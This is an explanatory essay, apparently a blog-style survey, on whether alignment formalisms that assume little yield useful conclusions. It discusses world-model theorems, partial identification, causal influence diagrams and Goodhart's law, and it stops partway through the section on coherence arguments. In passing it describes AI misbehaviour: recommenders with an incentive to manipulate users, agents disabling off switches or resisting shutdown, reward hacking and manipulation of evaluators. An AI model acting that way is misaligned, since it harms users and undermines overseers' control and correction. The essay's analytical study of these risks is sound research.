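# Weak assumptions and weak conclusions in AI alignment theory

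## What it means for a result about AI to assume little

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of the work involves training a system and observing what it does, and some involves definitions and proofs. A *formalism* here is a set of mathematical definitions, and the theorems that follow from them, that people use to reason about AI systems.

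The AI systems that most worry alignment theorists do not exist yet, and nobody knows how developers will build or train them. Some theorists respond by proving results that assume little about a system and therefore hold for a very wide class of possible systems. Such results are *assumption-light*. Researchers disagree about how much they are worth, because a result that assumes little about future AI is more likely to remain applicable as AI changes but may support only weak conclusions. "Assuming little" can mean several different things, and the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

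### Describing agents and building them

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Some formalisms specify one particular agent. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an idealised agent that considers every possible model of its world. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Its definition also assumes that the agent is outside its environment, is larger than it, and interacts with it only through fixed channels. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this assumption "dualistic".

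Other formalisms are *analysis tools*, meant for describing or diagnosing whatever system somebody builds. Causal influence diagrams, for example, show what a system optimises and which variables in its world affect which others. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts several proposals for safe advanced AI into this notation so that readers can compare them.

*Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* points out that designing agents and describing existing ones call for different theorems. A designer wants to prove that at least one agent has certain desirable properties. These properties can be very strong, because it doesn't matter if most other agents lack them. Someone describing existing agents wants to prove that every system meeting some condition must have some further property, and will accept a weaker property if the result covers more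 systems. The essay's example of design work is logical induction, a method for forming sensible beliefs about logical statements with finite resources. It was a real advance, but it is of little help in describing a cat, which probably doesn't contain a logical inductor.

In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, mattmacdermott (2023) doubts that describing all agents must be a harder version of building one. Writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays chess, and someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules.

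### What there is to assume, and what there is to conclude

A result about AI agents can make assumptions about at least six things. The first is the agent's goals, which theorists usually represent by a *reward function* or *utility function*, a rule that assigns numbers to states or outcomes. A theorem may cover one such function, a family of them, or all of them. The second is the agent's rationality, which is how well its choices fit its goals and beliefs. The usual strong assumption is that the agent is an *expected utility maximiser*, which always picks the action with the highest average utility according to its own beliefs.

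A result can also make assumptions about the system's architecture, such as whether it is a neural network or has a memory, and about the training that produced it. It can make assumptions about the environment, such as whether it has finitely many states, whether its rules stay fixed, and whether the agent sees all of it. It can also make assumptions about the data available to whoever is drawing the conclusion. The standard worry about data is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it.

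A result can assume little about an agent's design but a lot about its environment and competence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent enough at multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that its policy alone determines, to within some error, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training, and it does not require the agent to maximise expected utility. But the environment must be finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by unchanging rules, and every state must be reachable from every other. The competence condition is also strong, because on every goal up to a certain complexity, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance.

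The same unevenness can go unnoticed in informal arguments. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the argument that AI agents will tend to seek power may depend on assumptions about architecture, learning capacities and training environment, though it seems to need only that the agents have goals of some kind.

Conclusions vary as much as assumptions do. Here they are from roughly weakest to strongest, for an imaginary agent with an off switch:

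- A classification sorts systems into kinds. In one proposed design the agent's reward depends on whether the switch works, and in another it doesn't.
- A possibility claim ("this can happen") needs a single case: there is a reward function under which the agent's best policy disables the switch.
- A tendency covers many or most cases, for instance most reward functions in some family. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as power or survival, is a claim of this type.
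- A *bound* is a proved upper or lower limit on a quantity whose exact value is unknown: the agent disables the switch in at most 3% of runs.
- A *guarantee* is a proof that the system will stay within a stated limit whenever stated conditions hold.
- A design is a recipe for building an agent that has the wanted property.

The order is only rough. A bound of "at most 100%" is on the list's fourth rung, but it rules nothing out. A conclusion like this, which any behaviour would fit, is *vacuous*.

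### Weaker assumptions, weaker conclusions

Assumption A is *logically weaker* than assumption B if every system that satisfies B also satisfies A, but some systems satisfy A and not B. For example, assuming that an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent is weaker than assuming that it succeeds at least nine-tenths as often.

A conclusion follows from an assumption only if it is true of every system that satisfies the assumption. So anything that follows from A also follows from B, while B may support further conclusions that are false for some system that satisfies A but not B. Weakening an assumption lets in more systems, any of which could be a counterexample, so the strongest available conclusion can only stay the same or get weaker.

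The world-model theorem shows this in numbers. Let p be the true probability that an action leads to a given state, n the maximum depth of the goals that the agent can handle (the number of sub-goals it must achieve in order), and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

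When p = 0.5 and n = 51, the error for a flawless agent (δ = 0) is at most 0.10. Weakening the competence assumption to δ = 0.75 doubles this limit to 0.20. Also cutting the depth to 3 raises the limit to 1, which is vacuous because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

A bound may be poor because the proof is loose, even if the assumptions support a better one. Ruling out a better result requires a counterexample, and Richens and colleagues construct one for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Their agent's policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so no proof could derive any information about those probabilities from its choices.

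### When an assumption costs nothing to drop

Logic limits how strong a conclusion a set of assumptions can support, but actual theorems often prove less than they could, or rest on assumptions that their proofs never use. Mathematicians routinely look for unused assumptions. Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*, do this for a standard fact about vectors, using Lean, a program that checks proofs. Their proof concerns vector spaces, where one can divide by any nonzero scalar, but it never divides. When they replace the vector space with a more general structure, two steps fail. One needs the order of multiplication not to matter, and the other needs a nonzero scalar times a nonzero vector to be nonzero. Once they restore those two conditions, Lean accepts the more general theorem with the same proof.

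The world-model theorem also assumes more than its proof needs. It requires competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only n of them. To estimate the probability p, we give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can open with move *a* and then see the state in question at most k times in n tries, or open with move *b* and then see it more than k times. A competent agent opens with the move whose outcome is likelier. We repeat this for different values of k, and the value at which the opening move switches, divided by n, is roughly p.

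*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplifies the bets. In the original, each branch combines a huge number of alternative sequences of events. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives in total, such as "the state follows r times running" or "the state fails to follow s times running". The agent now has to be good at far fewer things, yet for failure rates below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the earlier bound.

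An agent that can handle all the goals can also handle the two-alternative ones, so the sharper estimate already followed from the original assumption, though nobody had found it. The weaker assumption may seem to yield a stronger conclusion, but it can't imply anything that the original assumption doesn't.

Other assumptions turn out to be doing work. The original theorem covers only agents whose policy is deterministic. Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomise, and this has a price. With goals of depth 101, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the guaranteed error goes from about 0.09 to about 0.18. As δ approaches one half the bound blows up altogether, because an agent with that failure rate can toss a fair coin between the two branches every time, and a coin reveals nothing. (That defeats proofs built on either-or goals. Some other proof might survive it.)

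After making the concessions needed to handle randomness, Cifuentes can also let part of the environment be hidden from the agent without making any more. Oddly, the result then covers even agents that cannot tell any state from any other. This is possible because Cifuentes still assumes that goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a fully hidden world could be optimal and know nothing about that world.

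A theorem's assumptions may also be stricter than its conclusion requires. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound is vacuous for all of them. A simplified version of the recovery method still produced a model with low average error. This is only one small artificial environment, but it is enough to show that a conclusion can still hold when an assumption used to prove it fails.

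### Partial identification and the price of a precise answer

Econometricians have studied the trade-off between the strength of assumptions and the strength of conclusions for much longer than alignment theorists have. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, summarizes the logic of empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions". He writes that for most of the twentieth century, researchers thought that data and assumptions either determine a single value for a quantity or fail to, and they chose assumptions strong enough to determine one. *Partial identification* instead works out the range of values that the data and stated assumptions leave open. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, traces the idea to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 derived an interval for the slope of a line when both variables are measured with error.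 Tamer describes the result as a "menu" of estimates, each with the assumptions it requires.

Suppose a developer runs an AI system through a large number of tests. The logs cover 90% of the runs, and 2% of the logged runs end in failure. How often does the system fail overall? Write u for the unknown failure rate among the unlogged runs. Then

overall failure rate = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × u.

With no assumption about the unlogged runs, u could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 11.8%. Manski (2003) starts from this formula for missing outcomes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. The width of the interval always equals the share of outcomes missing, here ten percentage points. If the logger keeps losing one run in ten, a million more runs will make the 2% estimate for logged runs very precise, but the interval will still be ten points wide.

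If we assume that the unlogged runs resemble the logged ones, then u is 2% and so is the answer. The added precision comes entirely from this assumption, which we cannot refute from the logs. The assumption may be reasonable if the logger drops runs at random, but if the logger goes down whenever the system crashes, it is badly wrong and makes the system look safer than it is.

Many intermediate assumptions are possible. If we assume only that unlogged runs fail at most five times as often as logged ones, the range becomes 1.8% to 2.8%. Another kind of intermediate assumption links several groups. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put their patients' survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups share one survival rate, that rate must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6.

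Manski gave the underlying trade-off a name in 2003, the *law of decreasing credibility*: the stronger the assumptions behind an inference, the less believable the inference is. It rests on the same subset relation as before. B is true only in situations where A is true as well, so nobody can consistently find B more believable than A. The law gives a direction and no amounts. Manski treats credibility as subjective and offers no recipe for measuring it, and a strong assumption can be cheap. In an ideal randomised experiment, with full compliance and follow-up, almost everyone accepts that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Nor is the dilemma fixed for all time. It applies to given data, and Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that better data can ease it. In the example, someone could repair the logger. (How to act on an interval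 is a further question, with decision rules of its own.)

A plausible assumption can be too weak to support any conclusion. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers researchers who use language models to label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, and want to know the true share of toxic ones without having checked any by hand. It seems safe to assume that the models label toxic texts "toxic" at least as often as they do harmless texts. But this allows the two rates to be equal, in which case the labels are unrelated to the truth. The true share could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, however many texts, prompts or models the researchers use.

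Outside evidence about accuracy helps. Suppose separate checks show that a model flags at least 90% of toxic texts and clears at least 95% of harmless ones, and the model flags 30% of a new collection. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the true share of toxic texts in the collection is then between about 26% and 33%. Using this evidence requires an assumption about distribution shift, namely that the model is about as accurate on the new collection as on the checked texts.

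In the limiting case of the logging example, which matters a good deal for AI, all the runs of interest are future runs of systems that nobody has built. The logged share is then zero, and the range without assumptions is 0% to 100%. A narrower range requires an assumption that connects the systems people can test to the ones they cannot.

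## The case that committing to little makes a formalism last

One way to connect the systems people can test to future ones is to assume only what almost any powerful system would satisfy. Yudkowsky argues in *Theory of (advanced) agents* (2017) that developers could build powerful agents in a great many ways, so "only very weak statements" are likely to hold for all of them. Theorists can still try to establish conditional claims of the form "if X then Y", and refute people who say that Y will happen without X.

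Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, built a research plan on a similar idea. They wanted to understand problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", because this would help whether such systems arrive in ten years or a hundred. They argue that justified confidence in a system requires knowing exactly what problem it is supposed to solve, which can be worked out before the system exists, and why this particular system solves it, which can't. As an analogy, they cite Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can build the whole tree, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess. Soares and Fallenstein admit that early work may prove irrelevant, but think doing nothing is riskier.

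Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that researchers should choose assumptions that make them less likely to trust an alignment scheme that doesn't work. If they trust such a scheme, they may lose everything, whereas if they reject one that would have worked, they lose some time. One way to make the worse mistake less likely is to make fewer assumptions. If scheme A depends on five variables and scheme B on four, then, all else equal, B is more likely to succeed. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, apply the same principle to research agendas. They argue that an account of how some research will reduce risk is weaker if it depends on many assumptions all being true.

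John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* gives a different reason for foundational work. Wentworth is looking for "True Names", mathematical formulations of a concept that keep working even when something optimises hard against them. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary may still extract information with subtler statistics. For instance, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but the leak reveals whether the signal is 0. If the engineers make the *mutual information* zero instead, the adversary can learn nothing from the leak, however they analyse it.

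This example does not really support committing to little. Zero mutual information implies zero correlation but not vice versa, so the formulation that holds up is the logically stronger one. Although it assumes nothing about the adversary's methods, it places a stricter requirement on the device.

### Three ways to last

*Durability* can mean that a result stays true, stays applicable, or stays in use. A correctly proved theorem stays true whatever happens in AI. But as *Agent foundations* (2025) points out, mathematics does not require axioms or theorems to reflect anything in reality. A theorem stays applicable only if the systems people build meet its conditions. Whether it stays in use depends on researchers, who may keep working with a theorem that fits no real system or forget a widely applicable one.

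A formalism can last without staying applicable. The theorems about AIXI are still true and people still discuss it, but it describes an agent that is uncomputable and sits outside its own environment, unlike any real agent. The arguments for assuming little are mostly about keeping a formalism applicable.

### Why counting assumptions doesn't work

If a theory needs five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it needs only two such assumptions, the chance is 64%. This seems to be a strong case for making fewer assumptions.

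The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which is rarely plausible. If we know only that each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from 0%, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if they always hold or fail together. For two assumptions, the range is 60% to 80%. So the theory with five assumptions may be safer than the theory with two. Assumptions about future AI tend to hold or fail together. If developers keep using roughly today's training methods, many separate assumptions about architecture, data and learned behaviour will all come true.

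The number of assumptions also depends partly on how someone writes them down. "The agent is an expected utility maximiser" can be written as one assumption or, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as four equivalent axioms about the agent's preferences. If the single statement has an 80% chance of being true, then there is also an 80% chance that all four axioms are true. Someone who gives each axiom 80% and multiplies gets 41%, even though they have no new information about agents.

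The argument avoids both problems if it compares assumptions by implication. As in Manski's law of decreasing credibility, an assumption is at least as likely to hold of a future system as any stronger assumption that implies it, however many sentences each takes to state.

Worley's advice for shortening the list gets the implication backwards. Worley says to replace an assumption X with W if X can be deduced from "a simpler and more likely" W. But if W implies X, W cannot be more likely than X, because X is true whenever W is. Deducing X from W is worthwhile when there is good evidence for W, since X must then be at least as probable, but it doesn't reduce what the theory commits to. A theory can commit to less by replacing X with something X implies, if the argument still works.

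One of Worley's worked cases does correctly identify the weaker assumption. An alignment scheme that relies only on an AI's algorithms and behaviour should work whether or not the AI has a mind, while a scheme that engages with its mind needs it to have one. The first scheme therefore assumes strictly less. Yet Worley recommends the second, because behavioural schemes have to optimise some measure of good behaviour, which tends to diverge from what people actually want, and Worley expects algorithmic schemes to be too complex for humans to get right. Both claims are disputable, but they led even a strong advocate of fewer assumptions to reject the weaker assumption on the grounds that no workable scheme could be built on it.

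The argument from implication also applies only when one theory's assumptions imply the other's, which isn't true of most rival theories. The world-model theorem in the previous section requires a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, while causal influence diagrams require a known causal structure. Neither assumption implies the other, so we can't tell from logic alone which tool is more likely to stay applicable.

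### Causal influence diagrams

Causal influence diagrams are one of the better candidates for a formalism that has lasted. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines them with three kinds of node. A *decision* node is something the agent chooses, a *utility* node is something it is trying to maximise, and *structure* nodes are all the other variables. Arrows represent direct causal influence, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop, and the diagram contains no numbers.

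The paper defines an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has one on a variable if its decision affects its utility by influencing that variable. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node.

Take a recommender system that chooses a post to show a user and gets utility from clicks. The post affects clicks directly, and it also affects them by changing the user's opinion:

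- post shown → clicks
- post shown → user's opinion → clicks

The second path goes through the user's opinion, so the system could have an incentive to manipulate it. The user's *original* opinion also affects clicks, but the system can't change it, so no path leads from the post to it and the test rules out an incentive to control it.

Finding a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose that a calm post leaves the user moderate and an inflammatory one leaves the user agitated. Here are two made-up sets of click rates, both compatible with the same diagram:

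| Post and user | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post, moderate user | 10% | 10% |
| Calm post, agitated user | 20% | 11% |
| Inflammatory post, moderate user | 12% | 12% |
| Inflammatory post, agitated user | 30% | 12% |

In both cases the inflammatory post gets more clicks, so an optimal recommender shows it. To check for an incentive, we keep that post and ask how many clicks it would get if the user's opinion were what the calm post would have made it. In the first case the rate falls from 30% to 12%, so the agent gains from changing the user's opinion. In the second it stays at 12%, and there is no incentive. (The recommender still agitates the user in the second case, but as a side effect, and the definition deliberately leaves side effects out.)

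When there is no path, the conclusion is much stronger, because it holds for every possible set of numbers. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The user's changed opinion then has no path to the utility node. Researchers have since developed training methods from this kind of analysis. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) presents the graphical tests as ways to rule out incentives, and calls them complete because they do so whenever the graph alone is enough.

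This tool assumes nothing about architecture and needs no numbers. The incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, but the proof that a missing path rules it out works for any policy, so that half of the test also covers incompetent agents.

The tool's assumptions are in the arrows, particularly the missing ones. Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero, but leaving one out commits the modeller to there being no direct influence. A modeller who draws every arrow that might belong therefore assumes very little and will rule out very little. The recommender redesign works only if the click predictor ignores changes in the user's opinion, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can easily absorb the effects of posts the user has already read. The utility node is also an assumption. If training has produced a system that pursues something other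 than its training objective, a diagram drawn with that objective may rule out an incentive that the system has.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The modeller must know the causal relationships, the test cannot compare the strengths of two incentives, and diagrams do not easily represent causal relationships that change over time. They add that designers often know the relevant causal structure because they chose much of it.

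The diagrams are still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses them to define the problem of getting an AI to report honestly on things its developers can't observe. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather, but nobody has measured the sunshine. The developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) extends the framework and lists earlier applications to reward tampering, deception and manipulation.

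*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies the diagrams to agents built on language models. It prompts an agent to draw a diagram of its task, use the diagram when acting, and revise it as the task goes on. The diagrams in the 2021 paper were meant for supervised learning, simple trial-and-error problems and the choice of a policy in a fixed environment. The same three kinds of node also suit language-model agents, which is decent evidence that assuming nothing about architecture helped. But mostly the notation has carried over, and the theorem offers no protection if the language model leaves out an arrow.

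Other papers cite the work mainly to distinguish their own from it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues "descriptive" because it identifies incentives that a system already has. The 2026 paper aims instead to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether its behaviour changes.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In their basic setup, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a measure, and accepts only states of the world where the measure is above some threshold. The first two kinds of failure require only this selection. The third requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and the fourth requires a second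 agent.

| Kind | What they assume | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus random noise | States with a high measure tend to have a lower goal value than the measure suggests |
| Extremal | The known relationship between measure and goal holds only in ordinary states | Selecting extreme states can break the relationship |
| Causal | The regulator intervenes on the measure or on a related cause | The measure can change without the goal changing to match |
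| Adversarial | Another agent has different goals and responds to the measure | That agent can make the measure less useful, or harmful |

These assumptions are very weak. The regulator could be a government, a teacher or a training algorithm, and the setup doesn't depend on neural networks. The conclusions are correspondingly weak, covering how a measure can fail but not when it will or how badly.

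The damage depends on further assumptions even for the regressional kind, which Manheim and Garrabrant say "cannot be avoided". Suppose the goal and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A state with a measure of 4 then has an expected goal value of 2, and a state with a measure of 8 has one of 4. The measure is twice the expected goal value, but pushing it higher still helps.

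Now suppose the measure is exactly right 99% of the time and 100 points too high the rest of the time. If we accept every state that scores at least 1, the average goal value is about 1.4. If we raise the threshold to 10, nearly every state we accept is one the measure scored wrongly, and the average goal value drops to 0, which is no better than picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general result of this sort in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Which one applies depends on how common very large errors are. Predicting how much harm optimisation will do therefore requires some knowledge of the errors, and the four-way classification does not describe them.

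The classification has had practical uses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the categories to experiments in which a model was optimised against a learned reward model, an imperfect stand-in for a "gold" score. In a causal Goodhart failure, for example, the reward model might learn to favour length because informative answers are often long, and optimisation would then produce longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect their experiments to capture the adversarial kind, because the models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose. They warned that the measured trends might break down once models could. The classification predicted no numbers, but it gave the researchers a reason not to extrapolate those trends.

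More recent work uses the four kinds less. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant for Goodhart's law in general. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also starts from Goodhart's law but sorts cases into its own four levels, according to whether a model exploits superficial features, internal representations, the evaluator or the surrounding environment. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites the classification and offers another, with a formalisation meant to avoid independence assumptions. Mateusz proposes yet another in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The 2018 paper is still a standard reference, but people who need to sort actual cases often prefer categories that assume more about the systems involved.

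### Other reasons a tool might survive

Both tools assume little in some respects and both are still around. That doesn't mean they are still around because they assume little.

A classification can survive because it is too vague to be wrong. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes roughly this complaint about an earlier version of the four kinds. It says that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that it is hard to show the categories don't overlap when some are statistical and others refer to agents. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already conceded that the adversarial kind was less clear than the rest, and that a later paper on failures involving several agents had clarified less than he had hoped. Vagueness is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the classification's survival. It explains the survival of causal influence diagrams less well, because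 a given diagram yields a definite answer that can be false of the real system.

A claim can also last because it is close to true by definition, as the same essay says of regressional Goodhart. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest person probably isn't the best player, but this is just what "imperfect" means, and height is no worse a guide at the top of the range. I think this is mostly right about the bare claim that an inexact measure diverges from the goal, though people do underestimate by how much.

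The useful half of the diagram test is also nearly true by definition. If the arrows represent all the causal influences and no path goes through a variable, the agent can't affect its utility through that variable. The test is still useful because it is easy to overlook a path in a large diagram. But most of the risk of error lies in drawing the diagram, and the proof can't reduce that risk.

The diagrams have lasted in good part because their original authors kept working on them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) replaced incentive definitions that its authors had published the year before. The 2021 paper revised the framework again and corrected a 1999 criterion for when information is valuable, which, taken literally, gives the wrong answer on a simple example. Carey's thesis then added a new kind of incentive and extended the analysis to several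 decisions. The Causal Incentives Working Group runs a tutorial and a series of introductory posts. Everitt is also an author of the 2026 paper on latent knowledge.

Assuming little may have made this upkeep easier. The definitions don't mention an architecture, so nobody had to rewrite them when language models arrived. But a group this persistent might have maintained a more specific theory too. The prompting method of 2025 is better evidence than the group's own papers because it came from outside the group.

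The last explanation is survivorship. If we look only at tools still in use and notice that they assume little, we learn nothing about the ones that disappeared. Suppose theorists proposed 40 formalisms with weak assumptions and 10 with strong ones, and a tenth of each kind lasted. Four of the five survivors would have weak assumptions, even though weak assumptions had made no difference to whether a formalism lasted.

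A fairer test would start from a list drawn up in advance. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda lists six research topics, chosen partly because they should matter for almost any advanced AI. The results are mixed. Work on reasoning under logical uncertainty led to logical induction. The problem of designing an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown was still open enough in 2024 that Carey devoted a chapter to it, using causal influence diagrams. But eight years after the agenda appeared, Rice and Manheim found that researchers still disagreed about how this kind of work was supposed to reduce risk, and they distinguished four partly conflicting arguments for it. Finishing the test would require a matching list of more specific theories from 2014 and a count of how many are still in use.

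## The objection that weak assumptions give only weak conclusions

Critics of assumption-light theory expect that its formalisms, even if they stay in use for decades, will not help anyone trying to make an AI system safe. They object that the theory provides no guarantees, no designs and no decisive predictions.

A theorem about a wide class of systems must be true of even the worst system in the class, so if the class contains both safe and dangerous systems, the theorem cannot show that a particular one is safe. The world-model theorem, for instance, holds whether the agent helps people or deceives them. Developers who want a safety guarantee must add an assumption about their own system, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than that assumption.

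Designers similarly complain that they must choose one system from a vast number of possible ones, while a theorem with weak assumptions describes only what those systems have in common. Knowing that every competent agent has a model of its environment doesn't help anyone decide what to reward an agent for. Causal influence diagrams are more useful because a missing path can rule out an incentive in a proposed design, but someone still has to come up with the design.

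A prediction is decisive if some possible observation would refute it. "Optimising this measure can eventually harm the goal" is hard to refute, because a measure that has worked so far may fail later. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it offers "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They are defending their own AI work against people who say it will destroy the world. Their target is an informal argument, but a vacuous theorem is open to the same complaint.

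David Thorstad states the general objection in the "Nothing from nothing" part of *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Building on work by Dmitri Gallow, he argues that no problematic kind of power-seeking follows without substantive assumptions about what AI agents are like and what they want.

The principle of "nothing from nothing" is right in that weakening an assumption never strengthens what follows from it. But real theories assume something, and how much follows from weak assumptions varies a lot from case to case.

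### What people can build on an imprecise theory

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a theory of intelligence would be more like the theory of momentum or the theory of evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise formula, but biologists have no simple equation for an organism's fitness, a concept they can't do without, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality", and was sceptical of it.

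Ngo later added that some concepts stop making sense at the extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but it's unclear what a perfectly fit animal would be. If perfect rationality is equally unclear, theorems about ideally rational agents may not help much in understanding real ones.

Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of agency, replied that rationality is probably closer to fitness, but that not much depends on this. Biologists without a theory of evolution would want one, even if it never let them calculate an organism's fitness.

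Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that more depended on it. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the debate, sets out Shah's argument as three premises:

- It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels of abstraction above it.
- Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded rationality, which are theories about agents that are part of the world they reason about.
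- Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Computing is an example of what Shah means by levels. Engineers build processors out of logic gates, programming languages on top of processors, and search engines on top of programming languages. Nobody could explain a search engine by talking only about gates. Programmers can ignore the gates because each level does almost exactly what the level above requires. A less precise theory can still support conclusions one level up. For example, doctors who know that bacteria evolve can infer that overusing antibiotics will make the drugs less effective, and can use evolution to explain why.

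Some made-up numbers show why a second level is so much harder. Suppose a part works 90% of the time, a module needs ten working parts, and a system needs ten working modules. If parts fail independently, a module works about 35% of the time and the system about 0.003% of the time. With parts that work 99.99% of the time, the system works 99% of the time.

Another participant in the discussion replied that a theory doesn't need to be exact if it is mathematical and comes with error bars. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the levels above them allow for some failures. In the example, engineers could replace each 90% part with a group of eleven copies and use the majority's output. The majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so the system of a hundred such groups works about 97% of the time.

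But the engineers have to know the error rate, and the copies have to fail independently. If all eleven copies make the same mistake, a majority vote won't correct it. This is a serious problem for a theory of agency, because if the theory is wrong about how trained systems form goals, it is probably wrong in the same way everywhere people apply it.

Shah doubted that theories of embedded rationality would ever have error bounds tight enough to be useful, and noted that theories of why deep learning generalises mostly didn't have them either. The world-model theorem, which is newer than this exchange, has explicit error bounds, but they were vacuous for every trained agent, which supports Shah's doubt.

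Demski also disputed the idea that confidence has to come from precise predictions. In computer security, people want an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely, and they don't usually need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system somebody actually builds, and that it is hard to get from a theory of rationality to confident assumptions about a particular trained network.

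The wiki entry also suggests that even a precise theory of how to build agents from the ground up might not help much with AI systems that developers built some other way. A theory like logical induction would have this problem however exact it became.

Shah held these views with "weak confidence", and they are mainly an objection to using a general theory to build something. An analysis tool can work with only one level of theory. For example, someone who draws a causal influence diagram of a recommender system is reasoning about that system directly. Shah was more hopeful about imprecise conceptual work on machine learning safety for the same reason. That work is about existing machine learning systems, so nobody has to build further theories on it.

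### Every behaviour maximises something

*Coherence arguments* are the standard example for the charge about predictions. They are meant to show that an agent whose choices are inconsistent in certain ways follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A superintelligent agent would presumably fix any such flaw that was worth fixing, so people should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people think expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this danger doesn't follow, because every possible agent maximises some utility function.

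A robot that makes two moves, each left or right, has four possible histories: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. If it goes left and then right, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other three, and the robot has maximised it. If it had gone right twice, we could have assigned the 1 to right-right instead. The claim that the robot maximises utility therefore fits all four histories, so we can't use it to predict what the robot will do. The claim is also true of a robot that only twitches, or one that walks to its own off switch.

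Shah's version also covers agents that respond to events. The agent gets one unit of utility at every step where it does what its policy prescribes given the history so far.

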